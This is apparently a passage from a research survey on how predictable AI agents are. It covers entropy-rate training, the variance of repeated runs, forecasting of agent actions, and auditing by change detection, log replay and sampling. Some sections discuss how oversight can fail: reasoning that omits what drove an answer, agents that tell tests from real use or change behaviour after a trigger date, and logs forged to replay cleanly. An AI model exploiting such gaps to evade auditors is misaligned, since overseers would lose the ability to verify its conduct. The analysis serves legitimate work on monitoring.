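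Two smaller tests showed the same preference. In one, the agent could give up 5% of its reward to switch off a moving obstacle. In the other, it could walk around slippery ground where it had a 35% chance of spinning. Agents trained for predictability consistently switched off the obstacle and took the detour, while agents with plain training did not learn to do either.

Simulated walking robots lost more reward as the weight increased. Each cell gives the average reward, with the entropy rate in brackets. "Sampled" means the robot drew each action at random from its policy, and "fixed" means it always took the policy's average action.

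| Robot | Plain, sampled | Plain, fixed | Weight 0.05, fixed | Weight 0.5, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,466 (1.19) | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,414 (−0.16) | 1,212 (−1.98) |
| Ant | 2,459 (0.80) | 3,014 (0.52) | 3,185 (0.27) | 1,218 (−6.44) |
| Half-cheetah | 4,151 (1.01) | 5,192 (0.82) | 5,116 (0.27) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

The first two columns compare random and deterministic versions of the same trained robots. Removing the randomness lowered the entropy rate in all three cases, and the average reward rose by 23% to 28%. Sampling is useful for exploring during training, but here it seems only to have reduced reward afterwards.

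The small weight lowered the entropy rate further without a clear loss of reward. With the large weight, the walker and the ant lost about 60% of their reward. The ant stayed upright longer than after plain training but earned much less per step, perhaps because it moved less. Most of these averages have standard deviations above 1,000, so the small gains at a weight of 0.05 may be due to chance.

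All these entropy rates come from forecasts by trained models. Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not test whether people found the cars or robots easier to anticipate.

### Limiting the information an agent uses

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalizes agents for the information they use, measured as mutual information, so they learn simpler policies that rely on fewer bits.

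The Touchette–Lloyd inequality implies that such a limit can also reduce control. If the camera stabiliser could use only 0.531 bits of information about each displacement, it could move the right way at most 90% of the time. An information limit therefore discourages the actions that keep the picture steady, while the entropy-rate cost does not.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots, using a version of their method built on a different training algorithm. They also included DDPG, an older algorithm whose policies are always deterministic. The table again gives reward, with the entropy rate in brackets.

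| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-rate cost, weight 1 | 6,173 (−0.70) | 11,134 (−0.02) | 1,557 (−4.28) |
| Entropy-rate cost, weight 0.5 | 5,236 (−0.27) | 11,015 (0.07) | 2,645 (−3.69) |
| Information limit, 2 bits | 2,085 (1.81) | 5,105 (2.94) | 2,667 (0.98) |
| Information limit, 5 bits | 5,640 (1.92) | 6,004 (2.55) | 2,457 (1.19) |
| DDPG | 1,371 (4.14) | 10,830 (3.84) | 1,080 (0.89) |

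The deterministic DDPG policies had by far the highest entropy rates for the ant and the half-cheetah. A robot with a deterministic policy can still move in ways that a trained model predicts poorly.

The entropy-rate cost gave the lowest entropy rates throughout, as expected, since it is the only method that aims to lower them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore call the comparison only qualitative. To make the forecasting models comparable, they also replaced the part of the 2021 method that compresses observations with one that passes them on unchanged, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. The results show that limiting information and lowering the entropy rate are different goals, but they are weak evidence about which method achieves its own goal better.

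Another method from 2021, by Berseth and colleagues, penalises agents for visiting unfamiliar states. But an agent does not need to stay in familiar states to be predictable. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that almost always alternates between two states. Its next state is easy to predict, even though it spends equal time in each.

### Acting as others expect

When several agents share a road, one agent's unexpected actions affect the others. *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) has each agent apply its forecasting model to itself as well as to the others, to estimate what they expect it to do. The agent then adds to each plan's cost the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the plan from that forecast, multiplied by a weight λ. Deviations in the near future count more than later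 ones because forecasts will change as new observations arrive.

The penalty helps most when several choices are equally good and the hard part is agreeing on one. In one simulation, four robots at the corners of a square had to swap places with the robots opposite, and they could all pass on the left or all on the right. With the penalty, the robots settled on the side that the forecasting model favoured, and the average change to their plans at each step fell by three quarters.

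In simulated traffic, cars without the penalty got stuck in 30% of runs at a T-junction and 73% of runs at a lane merge, because each car predicted that the other would go. With the penalty, no cars got stuck in either scene, and the cars travelled 49% to 70% further. They also revised their plans more than cars without the penalty. Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that did not follow the road exactly, which pulled the cars off their intended paths.

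In another experiment, a simulated car planned its way through traffic replayed from recordings of human drivers. Each cell in the table gives the share of 30 runs that had a collision and the average distance travelled.

| Scene | No penalty | λ = 75 | λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43%, 75 m | 0%, 68 m | 0%, 56 m |
| Second crossing | 87%, 76 m | 0%, 55 m | 23%, 38 m |
| Intersection | 27%, 70 m | 0%, 73 m | 0%, 72 m |
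| Emergency | 53%, 61 m | 0%, 69 m | 0%, 60 m |

The moderate penalty eliminated collisions in all four scenes. It reduced the distance travelled at both crossings and increased it slightly in the other two scenes. The larger penalty shortened the distance further in every scene, but some collisions returned at the second crossing.

The car drove more like the human driver in the recording with the penalty than without it, probably because the forecasting model was trained on human driving. Staying close to the forecast also kept the car in situations like those in the training data, where the model's forecasts of other drivers were more reliable. But the recorded drivers could not react to the car, so the test does not show how people would respond to it.

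The method assumes that an agent's model matches what others expect. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that robots in one warehouse could share a model, or that car makers could agree on one. If the observer's expectations are wrong, meeting them can keep the agent from its goal. In one of their simulations, a robot had to reach one of two goals while an observer gave the other a 70% probability. With a weight of 20 or more, the robot moved as the observer expected. Each step strengthened the mistaken belief and raised the penalty for turning back, so the robot never reached its goal.

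## How well language-model agents can be anticipated

A language-model agent acts by writing text, some of which a surrounding program treats as commands to tools such as a web browser, a database or a mouse pointer. Much of its state is hidden from observers, and its behaviour varies between runs even when nobody intends it to. Several recent studies measure how much agents vary when they repeat a task, and a few test forecasts of what they will do next.

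### State, action and policy for a model that calls tools

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, describe an agent that operates a desktop computer as a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. The state is the condition of the computer, an observation is a screenshot, and an action is a click or some typing. A task is a starting state and a written instruction. The full state also includes the agent's memory, as it does for any agent.

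An agent's memory depends on its harness, the program that assembles the model's input. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent as a pair of model and harness. The simplest harness in the paper gives the model the first observation and the last four steps. Others add older steps that look relevant, replace old steps with a summary, have the model rewrite a plan before each action, or let it reason in writing before acting. Two agents built on the same model can thus receive different inputs from the same history and act differently.

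The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model writes some reasoning r before it acts, its policy is an average over everything it might have written:

π(a|h) = Σ P(r|h) P(a|h,r),

where h is the input the harness gives the model before it starts to reason.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds can begin its reasoning in three ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads it to search the database. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead it to ask the customer a question. If the agent samples from these probabilities, it asks a question 60% of the time. At temperature zero, it always begins in the most likely way, so it always searches the database, which it does only 40% of the time when sampling.

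### Where the randomness comes from

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling, the most obvious source of randomness, but runs can still differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, while adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. A server that handles many users' requests at once may group its sums differently as the load changes. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the model then bases the rest of its output on that token.

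Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute the variation they see at temperature zero to causes of this kind in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent at temperature zero does not quite have a deterministic policy for an observer who cannot see what else the server is doing. The study could not remove sampling from every model, because reasoning models (those trained to write long reasoning before they answer) do not let users set the temperature.

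The agent's surroundings also change, as companies move their databases, rename fields and update the tools it calls. The model can change without notice too. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* that the provider decides which version of a model runs under a given name, so the same prompt with the same settings may give a different output later. A log that spans such a change contains actions from two different policies.

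Training affects randomness too. Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for good answers, which tends to concentrate probability on the kinds of answer that earned a reward. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that without countermeasures the entropy of the next token fell sharply early in training, while performance levelled off. They fitted the relation

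R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is the model's test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants. By this formula the model gains performance by using up entropy, and it can gain no more once the entropy reaches zero.

A whole response can be hard to forecast even when each token has low entropy, because the entropy adds up across tokens and reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length. A response of 100 tokens with 0.3 bits each has 30 bits of entropy, while one of 5,000 tokens with 0.05 bits each has 250. The final action may still be easy to forecast in both cases, since many different texts can lead to the same tool call.

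### How similar repeated runs are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in two sets five times. The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. The second has the 26 tasks from τ-bench's airline customer service simulation that an earlier check had found free of errors.

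They measure the similarity of two runs in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs, ignoring order. Its score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a mutual information. If you pick one of the two runs by tossing a coin and then draw an action from it at random, the divergence is the information that the action's type gives about which run it came from. It lies between zero and one bit.

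The other score uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of actions into the other. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer sequence. For example, the runs "search, open, copy, answer" and "open, search, copy, answer" have identical action frequencies, so the first score is 1, but turning one into the other takes two edits, so the second score is 0.5. If the second run were "search, search, open, answer", the first score would be 0.84 and the second would still be 0.5.

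Rabanser and colleagues found that when agents repeat a task, they are substantially more consistent in how often they take each kind of action than in the order they take them. Runs were generally more alike on τ-bench than on GAIA, probably because τ-bench's customer-service tasks leave fewer ways to proceed. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

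Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but consistency improved little. The overall reliability score also rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. That score is a poor guide to how repeatable the agents' actions are, because the two trajectory measures together make up only a ninth of it.

Runs can be very similar even when an observer cannot forecast the agent. If an agent chose between two tools by tossing a coin at every step, long runs would contain nearly equal numbers of each, and the frequency score would be close to 1. Even the edit score would average at least 0.5, because two such runs of equal length match at half their positions on average. Interpreting either score therefore requires knowing what an agent acting at random would get.

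The same is true of a third measure, which scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs scores (2p − 1)², so four successes in five give 0.36 and three in five give 0.04. With only five runs, an agent with an even chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

Rabanser and colleagues also report a quantity they call predictability, which measures how well an agent judges its own success. After each task, they ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded, then compare its answer with the result. An agent scores well if its confidence is high when it succeeded and low when it failed. Recent models state more accurate confidence on average, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they failed. The measure does not cover actions, so an agent could score well even if nobody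 could predict any of its tool calls.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent may fail the same way every time or differently on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of error by asking a model the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and "error-incoherence" is the share of the total that comes from variance.

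For multiple-choice questions, the model gives a probability to each option, and the split uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f).

Here y puts all the probability on the correct option, f is the model's answer in one run, and f̄ is its average answer, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over all runs and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 90% in half the runs and 10% in the other half. Its average answer is fifty-fifty. The error is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is bias and 0.74 bits are variance, so the error-incoherence is 42%. A model that answered fifty-fifty every time would have an error of 1 bit and an error-incoherence of zero.

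Hägele and colleagues' main finding was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Because longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, they also split the answers to each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half.

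Instructing a model to reason for longer had a smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning that occurs without such an instruction may therefore be a sign of difficulty with the task rather than a cause of the variation.

The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. In another test, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

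Part of any such trend comes from the measure itself. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues record which tests the model's code passes and use squared error. If the code passes a given test with probability p, then

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p,

where the terms on the left are the squared bias and the variance. The variance share is therefore exactly p. A model that went from passing the test one time in ten to nine times in ten would go from 10% error-incoherence to 90%, although it now fails far less often. Over many tests, the measure is an average of the pass rates, with more weight on tests that fail often.

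This effect cannot explain the finding about length, because models score lower on questions that take them longer, and lower scores alone would reduce the measure. Comparing groups with equal scores is most informative. A model that always passes the same half of its tests and always fails the rest has an error-incoherence of zero. If it instead passes each test half the time, its error-incoherence is 50%, and an observer cannot predict which tests it will fail.

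Averaging several answers to the same question makes the result vary less. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and compared averages of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If variance made up half the error in single answers, it would make up 3% of the remaining error after averaging 32. An agent cannot average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

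Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This prediction goes well beyond the measurements. Inconsistent results do not rule out a stable goal, because an agent can pursue one goal by varied means and with varied success, as a security robot does when it randomises its route. Bias was also measured only on tasks with a known right answer, and training had not rewarded the models for something else. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and worry that bias would come to dominate where the training objective was wrong.

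### Removing randomness from computer-use agents

OSWorld is a set of tasks on a real desktop, such as editing documents and changing settings. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that one strong agent, based on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. The agent therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about four in ten tasks.

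They tested whether removing randomness from the agent would help. In one version, the temperature was zero and the server's calculations did not depend on other requests. In another, the agent also wrote a plan once and reused it in every run. Each cell below gives the success rate per run, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Agent | Ordinary sampling | Sampling removed | Fixed plan as well |
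|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

If every run of a task had the same result, the two figures in each cell would be equal, but they differ in all nine cells. The agents in the middle column made no random choices, so the remaining variation in their results most likely came from the computer, for example from a window that opened a moment later in one run than in another. A deterministic policy can act differently when its input differs, and a small difference can grow over a long task.

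Removing random sampling made two of the agents more reliable and one, Qwen, less reliable. The share of Qwen's successes that came from tasks it solved every time fell from 67% to 57%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that an agent without randomness adapts less well to small changes on the screen.

Cosmetic changes to the desktop also made some agents less reliable. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when two of the runs had such changes. The drop for GPT-5, from 45.4% to 41.6%, could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed.

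Clearer instructions had a larger effect. When the experimenters rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would check, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. There are several reasonable ways to follow an ambiguous instruction, and an agent may choose a different one each time, so someone who has read only the instruction cannot tell which it will choose.

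Starting from the clarified instructions, two rounds of planning based on earlier attempts raised GPT-5's share from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. All these figures measure success, and two successful runs may have involved quite different actions, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about how repeatable the actions were.

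### Comparing agents by what they would do

Fujikawa and colleagues compare agents' actions directly, without having the agents perform the task. They take recorded runs of the task, show an agent the history up to each step, and note the probability it gives to the next recorded action. They then take the logs of these probabilities and subtract their average. The resulting list of numbers gives the agent's position on a map.

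The distances on this map should reflect a quantity that matters for forecasting. For agents i and j with policies πᵢ and πⱼ, it is

K = Eᵢ Σ D(πᵢ(·|hₜ) ‖ πⱼ(·|hₜ)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choices, added up over the steps of a run and averaged over the histories hₜ that agent i actually reaches. K is thus the extra log loss per run from forecasting agent i with agent j's probabilities.

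Measuring K directly requires running every agent and having every other agent score the results. Fujikawa and colleagues did this for eight models in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The map ranked the 28 pairs of models in almost the same order as the direct measurement (rank correlation 0.95). The map typically overestimated K by a factor of 7.5, so it can show which agents are most alike but not how large the differences are.

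The researchers then placed 100 models on the map and compared the map with the models' actions when run. A model's actions were more similar to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of the remaining models. Measured by edit distance, the gap was 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five closest in success rate. Part of the similarity remained when neighbours were limited to other model families.

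The evidence is weaker outside ALFWorld, where the recorded runs came from. In three other environments, the map did about as well as success rates at finding models that behave alike. Each model ran each task only once, so some of the measured differences between models may come from variation between runs. The method also needs the probabilities of given actions, which many providers of commercial models do not reveal.

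Changing an agent's harness changes its position on the map. On τ-bench, adding two components together had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, with a median cosine of 0.90 between the predicted and actual shifts. In ALFWorld, the median cosine was only 0.63. An observer who knows how an agent behaves under one harness can therefore use that knowledge to forecast its behaviour under another, though not always reliably.

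No published study appears to have measured the mutual information between a language-model agent's actions at two times. The similarity scores cannot replace this measurement because they compare separate runs rather than different times within a run. An agent that makes the same calls in every run scores 1 on both of Rabanser and colleagues' measures, but its actions have no mutual information for an observer who knows the routine. If an agent tossed a coin at the start of each run to choose between two fixed routines with no tools in common, both scores would average 0.5, and the mutual information between any two of its actions would be one bit.

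With 20 types of tool call and several thousand runs, an analyst could estimate the mutual information between an agent's actions by counting pairs of them and comparing the result with a shuffled baseline. Where the probabilities of actions are available, as they were to Fujikawa and colleagues, the analyst can also calculate how much of the uncertainty about each action the full history removes.

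### Forecasting the next action

Szlatincsán and colleagues had two language-model agents, one playing a robot and one a human, share household chores in a simulator. Each agent predicted the other's next action before choosing its own. Both ran the same model at temperature zero. The experiment covered four models and 1,000 tasks, and varied how much information the agents had about their partners.

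The results depend heavily on what counts as correct. Under lenient scoring, a forecast is correct if it matches either the partner's current action or its next one, while strict scoring counts only the next one. The table shows the best results for predicting only the type of action, such as "pick up" or "navigate", all of which came from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Information and scoring | Robot forecasts human | Human forecasts robot |
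|---|---|---|
| Partial view, lenient | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Partial view, strict | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| Full view of the house, strict | 43.8% | 45.9% |

Much of the apparent skill came from recognising what the partner was already doing. Strict scoring lowered accuracy by more than a third on average. When forecasts also had to name the objects and places involved, they were right at most about a third of the time, even under lenient scoring.

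An observer with a copy of an agent can forecast its behaviour only if the observer also has the agent's input. Each agent had a copy of its partner's model, but the two had different instructions and histories, and neither could see what the other had written.

When the agent based on DeepSeek V3.2 played the robot with no shared information, it forecast the type of its partner's action correctly 27.9% of the time. It would have scored higher by always answering "done", which was the only correct answer for 39% of its forecasts because the partner had already finished its work. The same model was the best of the four at completing the tasks, so skill at a task does not imply skill at forecasting others who do it.

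Requiring forecasts also lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons where agents had only a partial view of the house. Szlatincsán and colleagues think that agents sometimes left a job undone because they expected their partner to do it. Each setting had only one run, but chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more structured method that predicts better. A language model writes many short programs that could explain an agent's behaviour so far. The method then weights the programs using Bayes' rule and combines the most probable ones into a forecast. This resembles the voting rule for deterministic policies, except that a language model proposes the candidates and an allowance for noise keeps a single surprising action from eliminating a good candidate.

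Each program predicts one action at every step. The method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, each action that one program predicted and another did not multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.9/0.025, or 36. A few actions are therefore enough to single out a program, provided that one of the candidates fits the agent's behaviour.

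Jha and colleagues report up to 50% higher accuracy than other methods, including asking a language model directly for the next action. They tested their method in a grid world and in the simulator that Szlatincsán and colleagues used. Ten handwritten programs controlled the grid-world agents, which favors a method that searches for programs. The simulator is a fairer test because language models controlled its agents, but there the method made only one forecast per run, near the end, and had to predict only which tool the agent would use.

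People also took part in the grid-world experiments, some as players and some as forecasters. The method predicted the human players' behaviour about as accurately as the human forecasters did. That comparison does not show how well people can anticipate a language-model agent with dozens of tools.

### Reading internal states and written reasoning

An observer may also see the activity of the model's network or the reasoning it has just written. For an ideal observer, who knows how this information relates to the agent's next action, it either lowers the average uncertainty about that action or leaves it unchanged. For the refund agent, seeing the reasoning removes all 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether it will search or ask.

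A real observer can do worse with the extra information than without it. Suppose an agent states in its reasoning which of two actions it will take, but takes that action only 60% of the time. An observer who trusts the text and assigns the stated action a probability of 95% has an average log loss of 1.77 bits. An observer who ignores the text and assigns each action 50% has a loss of one bit. An ideal observer would assign the stated action 60%, for a loss of 0.971 bits. The text can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.029 bits, far less than the 0.77 bits added by trusting it too much.

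In tests on earlier kinds of agent, plans were especially useful for predicting behaviour. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared agents that plan explicitly, agents that seem to plan inside their networks, and agents that do not plan. They forecast each agent's behaviour from its internal states and, separately, by simulating it in a learned model of its environment. The explicit plans were much more informative than the network activity of the other agents. Using the plans to forecast actions was also more robust than simulation when the learned model was poor. Results for forecasting events were mixed.

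A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, even when it looks like an explicit plan. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the test concerned explanations of answers rather than forecasts of tool calls. A reader could still have foreseen many of the answers, since reasoning that omits the hint usually still leads up to the answer. The omission matters more for predicting the model's answer to the next question, where the hint may be absent.

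What a model writes about is not a reliable sign of what it can predict. When Szlatincsán and colleagues required models to make forecasts, the share of reasoning steps that mentioned the partner rose from 10–53% to 55–100%. DeepSeek mentioned its partner at almost every step, but when it played the robot with no shared information, its forecasts were the least accurate of all.

In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, answers that followed unusually long reasoning varied more than other answers to the same question. An observer who knows only that an agent has reasoned for longer than usual therefore has reason to be less confident in predicting its answer.

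## What predictability gives an auditor

An auditor checks an agent's conduct on someone else's behalf, usually from its logs. Predictable behaviour makes it much easier to notice that the agent has changed or to confirm what it did. It helps far less with finding out whether the agent ever acts harmfully in situations nobody has examined.

### Noticing a change

Suppose an agent takes its usual action 99% of the time until something changes, after which it does so only 90% of the time. An unusual action is ten times as likely after the change as before, so it provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.322 bits of evidence for a change. A usual action provides log₂ (0.90/0.99) ≈ −0.138 bits, which is slight evidence against one. Once the change has happened, the average per action is

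0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × (−0.138) ≈ 0.208 bits.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. If the usual action instead falls from 60% to 51%, also a drop of nine percentage points, the average is only

0.49 × 0.293 + 0.51 × (−0.234) ≈ 0.024 bits.

Ten bits of evidence multiply the odds of a change by 1,024. To collect that much, the auditor needs about 48 actions from the first agent and 419 from the second (ten divided by each unrounded average). The second agent departs from its usual action so often that a few more departures are only weak evidence of a change.

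An auditor can detect a change more easily if the agent was predictable before it. If the first agent had never deviated, a single deviation would prove that something had changed, and an agent that now deviates 10% of the time would produce one after ten actions on average. If an agent instead goes from 90% to 99% predictable, the auditor has to notice that deviations have become rarer. Each action then gives only 0.103 bits of evidence on average, so collecting ten bits takes about 97 actions.

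The auditor seldom knows when a change might begin. The standard CUSUM method keeps a running total of the evidence and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, so months of normal behaviour cannot hide a new problem. If the alarm threshold is ten bits, false alarms come at least 1,024 actions apart on average, which could still mean several a day for a busy agent. Each extra bit doubles this minimum average interval but delays detection by about five actions for the first agent and 42 for the second.

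These figures assume that the auditor knows both rates and that the actions are independent. Counting single actions can miss a change entirely. If an agent that used to toss a fair coin starts strictly alternating between its two actions, it still uses each one half the time, but an auditor who compares each action with the previous one gets one bit per step. If a signal follower starts going left more often, the signal may have changed rather than the agent, so the auditor has to compare actions taken under the same signal colour.

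An auditor can learn of many changes without statistics, because the people who made them could have recorded them. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks keep a record of each agent's model version, harness, tools, access rights and surroundings. The record would also list the changes that invalidate earlier test results, such as a new model that could alter the tested behaviour or the removal of a critical control.

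### Replaying a run

An auditor can check a log by running the agent again and comparing the new run with the log. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, lists what must stay the same: the task, the model, the prompt, the tools, the parser for the model's answers, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. The log should record each attempt separately, with the inputs, results and errors of each tool call in order, and the settings that the provider actually received. A saved random seed helps, but a remote service may not reproduce the output from it.

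The second run can call the live tools or reuse their saved outputs from the first run. If it calls the live tools, a difference between the runs may come from new data rather than from the agent. If it reuses saved outputs, the auditor needs a rule for handling tool calls that the agent did not make the first time.

Some systems replay a run without running the model again. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores every response from the model and the tools under a hash, a short code computed from the request. During a replay, a request with the same hash gets the stored response, so the run always ends in the same state. *NovaFabric* (2026) offers a similar mode and treats a later call to a remote model as a new experiment, because providers change their models.

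A matching replay from stored responses confirms that those responses lead to the logged actions, but not that the model gave them. A forger who invented the responses and ran the same program on them would produce a log that replays perfectly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that keeps hashes of every prompt and response, which expose later edits as long as the editor cannot replace the hashes too. By default the tool keeps only the hashes, so an auditor could tell that a text had changed but not how.

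An auditor can test more by running the model again, but the value of a mismatch as evidence depends on how predictable the agent is. Suppose a log has 50 actions and the agent repeats each one with a probability of 99% if it has repeated all the earlier ones. An honest log then matches in full 61% of the time. At 90% per action, it matches only 0.5% of the time. A mismatch therefore casts serious doubt on a log only if the agent is very nearly deterministic. A full match is good evidence for the log in either case, because an invented sequence of 50 actions would rarely match the agent's unless the forger had a copy of the agent. But a full match does not show that the log is complete, that the actions were right, or that the agent would act the same way in a slightly different situation.

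Whether runs match also depends on what the auditor compares. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of older models on two invented financial tasks: investigating suspicious transactions and dealing with data errors. Each figure below is the share of cases in which all trials agreed.

| Model and task | Trials per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
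| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, data errors | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, data errors | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

On data errors, Sonnet repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, about a trade with a negative price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that refers a case to a human only in the first. In three transaction cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

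The number of trials matters too, because each one gives the agent another chance to choose differently. An agent that picks one of two options 90% of the time has a 73% chance of making the same choice in all of three trials, but only a 43% chance in all of eight. GPT-OSS and Sonnet both scored 84% for their decisions on data errors, but GPT-OSS did so over eight trials, which suggests it was more consistent.

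In Khatchadourian's records, agreement between repeated runs can also be misleading. The program entered a default decision when it could not find a valid one in a model's answer, so some matching decisions may be repeated failures to answer. A model that never called a tool scored 100% for using the same tools each time. In cases where the decision varied, the program had rewritten the logs with empty tool results, so nobody can use those logs to check whether the evidence supported what the agent said.

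A complete log can still be hard to use. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave a language model 44 run records in three forms and asked it to find particular pieces of evidence. When the records grouped files by stage and linked them, the model found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43% of the evidence when the same files were unsorted and 28% when it had only the final files, and no decisions could be replayed in either case. Full records also contain private data, which the recorder in *Chronicle* (2026) removes before it writes anything down. This protects customers, but it prevents auditors from checking the removed values.

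### Inferring from a sample

An auditor may want an upper limit on how often an agent does something forbidden. If the act makes up a share p of all actions, a random sample of n actions misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this probability falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

If an auditor samples about 30,000 actions and none of them is the act, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in at most one in 10,000 actions. If the act appears once in the sample, the auditor needs about 47,400 actions to make the same claim.

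A limit of one in 10,000 may not be very reassuring, because an agent that takes a million actions a day could still commit the act 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that a particular million actions include no such act, the auditor would have to check 950,000 of them.

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws each action independently and at random from all the actions the claim covers. Suppose the 30,000 actions come from 300 runs of 100 actions each, and each run is either entirely clean or entirely bad. The sample then contains only 300 independent observations, so the auditor can conclude only that at most about 1% of runs are bad. A sample taken before a model update does not cover the new version, and a sample of tests does not cover real use if the agent can tell the two apart.

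Determinism reduces the number of times an auditor has to test each situation, but not the number of situations to test. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 possible situations and commits the act the auditor is looking for in only one of them. If the agent is deterministic, testing each situation once will find the act. If it commits the act only 10% of the time in that situation, the auditor has to test each one 29 times to have a 95% chance of finding it, or 29,000 tests in all.

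Real agents face far too many situations to list, and a deterministic agent's action in one doesn't necessarily reveal its action in another, as the n log₂ m count showed. An agent might follow its instructions until a certain date and then always break them. The date is part of the state, so the policy is deterministic, but no sample from before that date includes a situation in which the agent breaks its instructions. Testing the agent 30,000 times in one situation before that date wouldn't reveal the change either.

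### Acts too rare for averages

An agent that departs from a fixed routine at random, once in 10,000 steps, has an entropy of

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits per step.

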